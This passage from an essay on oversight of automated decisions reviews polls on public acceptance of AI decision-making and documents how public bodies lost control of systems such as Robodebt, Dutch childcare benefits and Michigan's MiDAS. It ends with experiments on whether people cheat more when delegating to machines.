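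Law is also a poor guide to what ordinary people think. Two researchers read all the statements that organisations and experts submitted while Finland was drafting its law on automated decisions, according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*. They found citizens' views "conspicuously absent" and got the impression that the administration had carried out the reform on its own terms.

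## What citizens say about machines that decide

Pollsters have asked the public about AI in general far more often than about specific decisions people might face, such as one at a benefits office. Their results bear on the descriptive claim that democratic societies see uncontrolled delegation as a threat, but they depend heavily on the question asked.

The clearest recent support comes from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. But respondents did not have to give anything up for human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many rated protecting workers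 that highly, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents may also have understood "human control" differently, with one picturing a superintelligence that escapes from its makers and another a program that refuses loans.

The wording of a poll can strongly affect what people say about the speed of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national American polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The lowest figure came from CBS News and YouGov, who asked 2,051 adults in mid-September what companies should do about the speed of research and development. In that poll, 37 per cent chose the current pace. About a week later, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults a similar question but offered the options of stopping or slowing down "until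 their safety can be evaluated", and 14 per cent chose the current pace. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a week, so most of the gap probably comes from the added words. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February, while 16 per cent were not sure.

Wanting AI to slow down is also different from wanting to control what people delegate to it. Questions about regulation come a little closer to measuring the second. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March, and 65 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Castro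 cites a November survey by USC Annenberg, a separate institution in California, as further evidence of broad support for oversight.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, who commented on the poll for the university, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. That ranking, which Norbert Wiener shared in 1950, matters for the argument about domination.

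### Who makes the final decision

Few people want a machine to make the final decision about someone's life. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. The researchers asked about parole, loans, hiring, university places and who should get medical treatment first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide unsupervised, and between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI involved at all. Others would accept some help from AI, including 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole.

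The Rutgers researchers surveyed volunteers who matched the population on age, race, region and other characteristics, whereas AP-NORC drew its sample at random. People who answer online surveys for a market research firm may be unusually comfortable with technology, which would make the low support for unsupervised AI more striking, if anything.

The best European evidence is two years older and comes from *European Tech Insights 2024*. IE University in Spain, which runs an annual survey on technology, asked people in ten countries, "Are you comfortable with the following decisions being made by AI?" The sample was just over 3,000, according to Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI*. Respondents could accept full automation, accept AI with some human supervision, or oppose it.

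| Decision | Fully automatic | With some human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers with jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Eligibility and amounts for welfare | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Eligibility for an immigration visa | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

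People are less willing to accept machine decisions when a mistake would do more harm to the person concerned, which is roughly what Furendal and Lazar would recommend. The two surveys found nearly the same views on parole, despite using different methods on different continents in different years. In each, about a quarter of respondents would accept AI with a person in charge, and fewer than a tenth would accept AI deciding alone.

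A majority of Europeans accepted AI in welfare decisions, including 53 per cent of the Dutch, whose courts and journalists had exposed several faulty systems. Only Britain had a majority against. This is evidence against the view that citizens regard automation itself as a threat. However, most of those who accepted AI wanted supervision, which the question did not define. They may have pictured a caseworker who reads the file and can overrule the computer, but an official who approves flagged cases in bulk would also count as "some" supervision.

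People also seem to want several of the five conditions of control when pollsters describe them. In the Rutgers survey, 76 per cent supported visibility, saying companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. In the European survey, 86.5 per cent supported authorisation, saying governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for the six purposes in the table. That requirement is much stricter than any in the laws described above. Respondents may have liked the idea of being asked without considering whether they would actually vote on matters such as traffic lights.

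In the same survey, 60.9 per cent of respondents either did not know whether their government used AI to deliver public services or thought it did not. Government use of AI is evidently already hard for citizens to see, and many respondents gave their views on AI in welfare without knowing of a single example.

People's preference for a human decision is stronger when lethal force is involved. A memo from ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, describes a survey of 1,976 American adults in which 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision, and 75 per cent said AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. More reliable weapons could satisfy people who object only to unreliability, but not those who meant "always" literally, as Guterres presumably would. The survey can't show how many people belong to each group.

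### Polls on a handover

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll by Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, about futures that AI companies present as success. The firm surveyed slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent the country's adults. It found that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed an AI-run future negatively and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Most respondents thus agreed with the company leaders who in November disowned a handover to AI.

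The poll is useful because it included scenarios meant to be pleasant, and people who rejected AI rule even in those apparently objected to something other than catastrophe. Teslo thinks most people sense that such futures would erode their control and bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. This is plausible, but the percentages do not establish it. Respondents may still have feared a bad outcome because they did not believe the pleasant scenarios would stay pleasant.

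The 59 per cent majority against a world run by superintelligent AI was not overwhelming either. The other 41 per cent include anyone who was unsure, but they are too many to dismiss as eccentrics. A similar share to the majority, 58 per cent, said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, so part of what the poll measured may be a general dislike of AI. Respondents who would stop the technology altogether provide little evidence about the terms on which a government should delegate to it.

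### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

The best-known evidence on the other side also comes from IE University. In 2019, its *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported that a quarter of people in eight countries would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, its *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported that 51 per cent of European respondents supported the idea, in a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, some of them outside Europe. Support exceeded 60 per cent among those aged 25 to 34, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*.

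Both headlines go further than the survey question. *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (Sharecast News, 2021) reports that the researchers asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm, which is not the same as abolishing parliament. The question also combines two proposals. Having fewer politicians is popular in its own right, so a person who wanted that but had no strong view on the algorithm might well have agreed.

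The average also hides large differences between countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports majorities against the idea in Britain (69 per cent), the Netherlands (56 per cent) and Germany (54 per cent). IE University put British support at 31 per cent. This and the 69 per cent against add up to 100, so the published figures do not separately count people who had never thought about it.

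Still, a sizeable minority in several European countries seems willing to hand over political power. In the 2024 survey, IE University asked respondents to imagine an app that used their political opinions to suggest candidates, and then whether they would trust it to vote on their behalf. About 21 per cent said yes, rising to 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Poles were the most willing, at 33 per cent, and Britons the least, at 7 per cent. In the AP-NORC poll, 10 per cent of Americans had used AI, or planned to, in deciding whom to vote for in the 2026 midterms. Using AI this way, unlike the imaginary app, leaves the final choice to the voter.

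Many Europeans also accept machines that give the state more power over them. Biometric Update reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents in 2024 supported police and military use of AI, including facial recognition. In *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*, Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026) draw a similarly favourable conclusion from a global survey, but their employer, Boston Consulting Group, advises governments on digital services and has an interest in that conclusion.

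The 2025 results look quite different from those of 2021. IE University's *Europe tilts east* reports that researchers surveyed over 3,000 adults in ten countries in October 2025, with samples representative by age, gender, region and education. The university's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) found that 81 per cent would not trust AI to manage their personal finances and that 90 per cent would prefer an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. Europeans may have changed their minds since 2021, as they had used chatbots for three years by then, but the answers cannot show a trend because the university asked about parliament in 2021 and about bosses in 2025.

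### Experiments that change who decides

A survey experiment can isolate what people object to, unlike a poll in which everyone gets the same questions. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their reactions. If the versions differ only in who makes the decision, that difference explains any gap between the groups beyond what chance would produce.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) gave 572 participants different accounts of how the EU budget is decided. One group read that politicians decided, as they do now, another that an AI system decided alone, and the rest that politicians and the system decided together. Participants then rated the arrangement they had read about on three kinds of legitimacy: input (whether citizens can take part), throughput (whether the procedure is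 sound) and output (whether the results are good).

In Starke and Lünich's study, participants rated politicians acting alone highest for input. For throughput and output, they saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. They tended to regard the AI system as illegitimate when it decided alone. Adding AI therefore did little to lower their opinion of the process as long as elected people stayed in charge, but even then they noticed some loss of their own say. A defender of collective self-government would expect that complaint, although the study measured perceptions and involved no real budget.

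In a later, more detailed experiment, *Citizens' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Public Services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues asked people in Britain about imaginary AI systems for processing parking permits and immigration visas. They randomly varied several features, including how much a human official was involved, how accurate the system was, what it cost and whether applicants could appeal. This design, known as a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature raises or lowers acceptance when the others vary too.

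More human involvement tended to make people accept a system, but it had less effect on whether they thought the procedure fair. Accuracy, transparency, a right of appeal and the absence of a private company also helped. There was little sign that human involvement made up for a system's other faults, so an agency probably can't get the public to overlook an inaccurate program by putting an official in front of it. The preference for appeals and transparency is better evidence that people see uncontrolled delegation as a threat to freedom than any poll about "human control", because people had to weigh these conditions against lower costs and fewer errors.

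People do not prefer human decision-makers in every experiment. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo, Helberger and colleagues, 2020) gave Dutch respondents scenarios in which either a human expert or an AI made a decision about the media, health or justice. As a group, respondents worried about the risks that automated decisions pose to society, yet they often rated particular decisions by AI as highly as those by experts, or higher. Perhaps a general question reminds people of the worst story they have heard, while a scenario gives them an ordinary decision to judge. This is a reason to be cautious about every general poll described here.

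### Why the answers conflict

Distrust of politicians explains some of the support for algorithms. Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the IE centre that ran the 2021 survey, told CNBC that belief in democracy had been declining for decades. His predecessor, Diego Rubio, explained the 2019 result similarly in remarks quoted by TechCentral. Respondents were comparing an algorithm with the politicians they had, not with an ideal legislature. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that many Americans care less about making decisions themselves than about keeping self-interested people from making them. An algorithm can seem to solve that problem because it appears to have no self-interest, but the people who write it may have interests of their own.

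But distrust alone does not make people want machines to decide. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the vast majority still wanted humans in control. Europeans in 2021 may have liked the idea of giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm mostly because it wasn't a politician. Pollsters could test this by asking whether people would be as willing to give the seats to retired judges or to citizens chosen by lot.

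Hypothetical questions are also a problem, because respondents can approve of an app that votes for people, which does not exist, without giving up anything. Respondents to the Rutgers survey also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and got 48 per cent right on average, about what guessing would produce. Daily users of AI got 49 per cent right, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. Experience with failed systems may affect opinion more than knowledge of how AI works. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* cites a review of government AI projects in which public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the cases, partly because of earlier scandals.

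Approving of a decision is different from accepting someone's authority to make it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys people in many countries through its Global Dialogues, has asked whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives. A person can say yes and still want representatives, just as someone may admit that a neighbour would manage her money better but not give him control of it. The European question about bosses tests this distinction by asking people to choose between a human and an AI that is stipulated to be flawless. If only the quality of decisions mattered, everyone should have picked the AI, but 90 per cent did not. This counts against the idea that better performance would be enough to win people over. It does not prove that the public agrees with Pettit, because some respondents probably doubted that a flawless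 AI is possible or valued a boss's company.

The answers support a narrower claim than the one often made about democratic societies. Most people in the countries surveyed do not want machines to decide serious matters alone, and they want to know when a machine is involved. They do not object to automation in general, and a fair number, especially among younger Europeans, would go much further than any current law allows. It is mostly unknown whether they see uncontrolled delegation as a threat to freedom, rather than to jobs, safety or fairness, because hardly anyone has asked them in those terms.

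Majority approval would not make a delegation controlled. At most, it would partly authorise it, and a poll is a poor substitute even for authorisation because respondents cannot set terms or be held to them. Romania was the only country in the 2024 survey where most people, 56 per cent, accepted AI in parole decisions. If a secret model kept a Romanian prisoner in jail, he would still have no explanation or hearing despite that majority, and the prison service would be no better able to replace the model.

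## Cases in which public bodies lost control of automated decisions

Official inquiries and court records describe real public bodies that behaved in ways similar to the hypothetical cases of the Romanian prisoner and the city whose manager bought a fraud score without telling anyone. Three of the best-documented cases are an Australian debt-recovery scheme, the Dutch tax authority's pursuit of parents over childcare benefits, and a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud. In all three, public bodies demanded money from people, many of whom did not owe it.

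### Robodebt

Australian benefits for unemployed people and students depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants report their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the welfare agency, which also receives annual income figures from the tax office. Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that comparing the two sets of figures used to produce about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest and could require employers to hand over pay records.

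In July 2015 the government began a new procedure, which Australians came to call Robodebt. It worked like this:

1. Software spread the income in a person's tax record evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.
2. If the figures suggested an overpayment, the person received a letter asking them to confirm or update their income.
3. If they did not reply, or could not document their fortnightly earnings, the software treated the average as their real income and calculated a debt.
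4. The government demanded the money. It could add a 10 per cent fee, seize tax refunds and send in private debt collectors.

Centrelink had stopped asking employers for records, so people had to find their own payslips, sometimes from six or seven years earlier. The law required the government to prove that a debt existed, but now the person had to prove that it did not. Shifting this work to the public also made reviews so cheap that the department expected to carry out about 783,000 in 2016–17.

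An example shows how averaging creates a false debt. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first 13 fortnights of the Australian tax year. In January she leaves her job to study and claims a student benefit for the other 13. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while studying, truthfully reports this and receives 13 × 500 = A$6,500, which is what she is entitled to.

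Her employer's tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year, so the software calculates her benefit as if she had earned 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 every fortnight. At that income, her fortnightly benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The software calculates that she should have received 13 × 50 = A$650 and owes the other A$5,850. With the 10 per cent fee, the demand comes to A$6,435, although she actually owes nothing.

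She might even have helped to create the debt by truthfully confirming on the website that she had earned A$26,000 that year. Glenn describes a security guard who did this and received a debt of A$3,777.43, which fell to zero after he gave more details about his employment.

Averaging can also go wrong for people who claim all year. Under the same simplified rules, someone who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is entitled to nothing in the first and A$500 in the second. Averaging puts their income at A$1,000 in both fortnights and their total entitlement at A$100, which creates a false debt of A$400. Small irregular earnings cause the opposite error. Someone who earns A$200 and then nothing is entitled to A$950 in total, but averaging would allow them A$1,000. Glenn found that averaging had favoured some people and overcharged others, but the department had never modelled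 which was more common.

Very few people had earnings steady enough for averaging to work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. In an article on Austaxpolicy, he reports that among recipients with earnings, the share with stable income over the year ranged from under 3 per cent on youth payments to 5–10 per cent on parenting payments.

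Deanna Amato, who brought the decisive test case, had a history similar to that of the woman in the example. She worked full time for half the tax year and then claimed a student benefit. Centrelink sent its letters to an old address, and she learned of the debt when the government took her tax refund. The debt was A$2,754 according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), but just over A$3,200 according to Whiteford's *Debt by design* (2021). After she sued, Centrelink asked her employers for their records and reduced the debt to A$1.48.

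The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The debts were unlawful because an income average did not prove them, but some people did owe money. For them, recalculation from payslips confirmed a debt at least as large as the amount they had already paid. The total therefore overstates how much was never owed.

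### What officials knew about Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was necessary and that the new approach would "not change how income is assessed". Cabinet therefore approved a scheme that differed from the one officials went on to run.

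Beach quotes the royal commission's finding that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people investigated, including Morrison. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence.

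Deceiving the Ombudsman mattered because his office was supposed to let outsiders see how the scheme worked. Glenn criticised the confusing letters and the demand for old payslips, but accepted that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was little reassurance, since the main problem was the information the department didn't have. The department resumed the scheme after making some improvements.

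People could appeal their own debts, and many won, but for years no appeal changed the rule behind the debts. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims, counts about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging by the end of May 2017. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. When a former student challenged a debt of more than A$3,700 in court in 2019, Centrelink reduced it to about A$600 and then to zero, so the judge had nothing left to decide.

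In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. The government conceded Amato's case that November and stopped relying on averages alone, almost five years after its lawyers first warned it. It later refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2026 Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. This settlement can compensate people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

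### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013, after news broke that a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system, the tax authority set up teams to look for organised fraud. If a team suspected a childminding agency, the authority could stop payments to all the parents who used it. In one such case, in Eindhoven, about 300 families lost their benefit.

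The authority also used a risk model, trained on past applications, to predict which applications were likely to contain errors. Officials manually reviewed those with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation of why the model had selected an application. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

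The worst damage came from the way the authority recovered money. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid all of it could lose the benefit for the whole year. If childcare cost €20,000 and the state paid €18,000 of it, a mother who lacked receipts for €200 of her €2,000 share could have to repay the full €18,000. If officials also decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not get a standard repayment plan.

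The authority maintained that the law left it no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, agreed. In Australia, by contrast, claimants won at the tribunal and the government ignored the decisions. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount from parents. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the harsh interpretation for too long.

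Officials had known of serious problems well before that. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority's conduct in August 2017. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's 2020 report, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

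The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had fallen deep into debt, and some had lost their homes. More than 1,600 children from affected families spent time in care, and people often cite this as a consequence of the scandal. Statistics Netherlands compared the affected families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. The number is therefore weak evidence that the demands for repayment caused the removals, though it shows how vulnerable many of the families were.

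The risk model in this case only helped to choose files, though the case is often called an algorithm scandal. Many families came under suspicion because of the childminding agency they used, regardless of their risk score. Officials then applied a ruinous rule by hand, with the approval of judges. A fairer model would have changed which families were harmed, but any family it flagged would still have faced the same demand.

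### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS. When a claimant's information did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked once they had found work. Claimants had ten days to respond. If they did not, or if they chose certain answers, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case. They then had to repay the disputed benefit with interest, plus a penalty of four times the benefit.

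Claimants who sued the agency said that MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over three-month periods, so someone who lost a job halfway through a period could appear to have been working while claiming benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake two years later, but MiDAS also accused people of dishonesty. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records cannot show whether a person lied, misunderstood a form or had a careless employer.

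The state later reviewed the fraud findings made using MiDAS. Charette (2018) reports in *IEEE Spectrum* that 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the system made on its own were wrong. A better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. People played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. Some human involvement therefore did not guarantee a sound decision. The lower error rate does not show how much the officials helped, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

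The agency demanded almost $20,000 from Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the main state lawsuit, and seized his tax refunds before admitting that he had done nothing wrong.

The records are less clear about when Michigan officials learned of the problem, but they had notice by April 2015 at the latest, when claimants sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, after 22 months. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of due process, and a few months later the state agreed to pay them $20 million.

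### Which controls failed

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | No. The law did not permit debts based on averages alone. | Partly. The law allowed recovery, but not the use of nationality in the risk model. | Partly. The law allowed penalties, but only for intentional fraud. |
| Limited | No | No. Small errors could cost a full year's benefit. | No |
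| Visible | No. Letters did not explain averaging, and officials misled the Ombudsman. | No. Neither parents nor caseworkers knew why the model chose a file. | No. Many people never saw the questionnaire. |
| Open to challenge | Partly. People won their own cases, but the rule survived. | Partly. The highest court sided with the authority until 2019. | Partly. Many learned of the finding too late to appeal. |
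| Revocable | Yes, but ministers delayed | Yes, but officials delayed | Yes |
| Known to officials | Late 2014 | March 2017 at the latest | April 2015 at the latest |
| What stopped it | Legal advice and a test case | Press and parliamentary pressure, then a court ruling | Pressure from a lawsuit and a return to human decisions |
| Time from warning to stop | Almost 5 years | About 2½ years | About 4 months |

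For the three governments respectively, the last two rows refer to averaging, the all-or-nothing recovery rule and fully automated fraud findings. All three could have stopped much sooner, because nothing technical prevented them. In Australia, stopping would have left a gap in the budget, because the government had announced savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained Robodebt. A legal power to revoke a delegation is of little use to a claimant if the people who hold that power benefit from not using it.

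The programs were also simple. Robodebt's central calculation was a basic division, and MiDAS mostly compared records and followed fixed rules. Only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and it did not decide how much parents had to repay. The failure lay mainly in which decisions officials let these systems make, what evidence those decisions rested on, and what remedy was available to the people affected.

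Software made Robodebt much larger, but it did not create the scheme's legal error. The software was not ready in July 2015, so staff applied the new approach by hand for about a year and investigated roughly 100,000 discrepancies, according to Glenn. Debts based only on averages were unlawful whether a person or a computer did the calculation.

More capable software might have detected that Amato's job had ended, which would have prevented some false debts, but it could also have made the remaining ones harder to expose. Amato could see from the figures that Centrelink had averaged her income over the wrong months. A claimant whose debt came from a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs might have had no idea where to look for the error.

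### Maven and the school in Minab

Lawyers and journalists had time to intervene in the welfare cases, but decisions about military targets can take effect within minutes. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system built by the American company Palantir, helps military staff identify targets from large amounts of intelligence. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

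The cause of the strike is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

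Even if Palantir is right, that would not show that people had kept control. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military building, software that passed the entry on would have worked as designed. Someone still had to check whether the entry was current, and they needed enough time to do it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so the time anyone spent on the school can't be calculated from this rate, but it may be in the Pentagon's records.

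Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the Minab case is weak evidence of what AI did. It better shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out, since the company that supplied the language model could not say whether the model had been involved, and the public cannot check anyone's account.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, publicly presented Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement. He promised that it would make public tenders "100 per cent free of corruption" and said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step.

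Diella is called a minister but has much less formal power than one. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to sit in parliament to become ministers, so no program can hold the office. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he remains legally answerable for what Diella does. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of how people would oversee the system. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

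Since then Rama has announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. In December 2025 a court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest, because prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders. The case exposes a weakness in Rama's promise, because people still write Diella's criteria and enter the bids. The suspicions do not show that anyone tampered with Diella itself. But moving decisions from several ministries into one system could make the people who run it more powerful than any corrupt official they replaced.

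### What case reports leave out

Public inquiries usually investigate systems that have failed, so the cases above show how public bodies can lose control of automated decisions but not how often they do. The rate matters because three disasters among ten systems would be a reason to stop automating, while three among ten thousand would be a reason to look for what the three had in common. Audits of government algorithms can give a better estimate of the rate if auditors also choose systems nobody has complained about.

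Some failures receive little public attention. The Parliamentary Library's *Miscalculation* describes income apportionment, another Australian method of calculating benefits that the law did not allow. In its hypothetical example, a jobseeker whose reported earnings entitled her to A$526.50 over four weeks would have received A$463.80 under apportionment. Such an underpayment is a less serious injustice than a debt collector's letter, and far fewer people have heard of it.

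Even a careful court record can be misleading if officials withhold documents. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and said one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Five years after Murphy, Beach thought there was a strong case that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law, at least from 2017.

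Research on bail provides evidence that machines can outperform officials. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied hundreds of thousands of New York City cases in which judges had decided whether to release defendants before trial. The law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, and the researchers trained a program to predict this from information available at the hearing.

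Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. To get around this, the researchers relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, while some judges release many more people than others. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so the outcomes were known. The program then picked the riskiest of them to jail, until it had jailed as large a share as a stricter judge would. Its choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did. In a broader simulation, the program could have cut missed court dates by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

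This was a simulation, and real judges might have ignored the program or used it badly. They may also have cared about things it did not measure, such as what jail would do to a defendant's family. The result is still a serious challenge to anyone who would keep decisions with officials on principle, because if the estimates are even roughly right, judges were keeping thousands of people in jail with no benefit to the courts.

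Defendants wrongly jailed because of the program still need a hearing, and somebody has to answer for the choice to predict missed court dates. A court that adopted the program could provide both, so the usual objection that accuracy does not provide accountability is no reason to prefer the less accurate judges.

Accuracy also depends on control in a more practical way, because someone has to be able to check the results. Kleinberg and colleagues could compare the program with the judges because they had detailed court records. In Australia, Glenn told the department in 2017 that it could not say how many of its debts were too high or too low, and suggested that it check a sizeable sample.

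## Experiments on people who delegate to machines or review their decisions

Robodebt combined a bad formula, a reversed burden of proof and officials who misled the Ombudsman, so its history cannot show how much harm each did. Experiments can change one thing at a time, and researchers have used them to test whether people behave differently when a machine acts for them, and whether a person who checks a machine's decisions catches its mistakes. The results matter because many laws rely on human review to keep machines under control.

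### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with people recruited online, mostly in samples that resembled the American population. In the simplest task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

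Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
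| Goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the misreporting to the machine. This fits most of the results, but it does not explain why people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

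The 15 per cent figure should also be treated with some caution, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A participant who chose a middle setting without much thought therefore counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of these categories.

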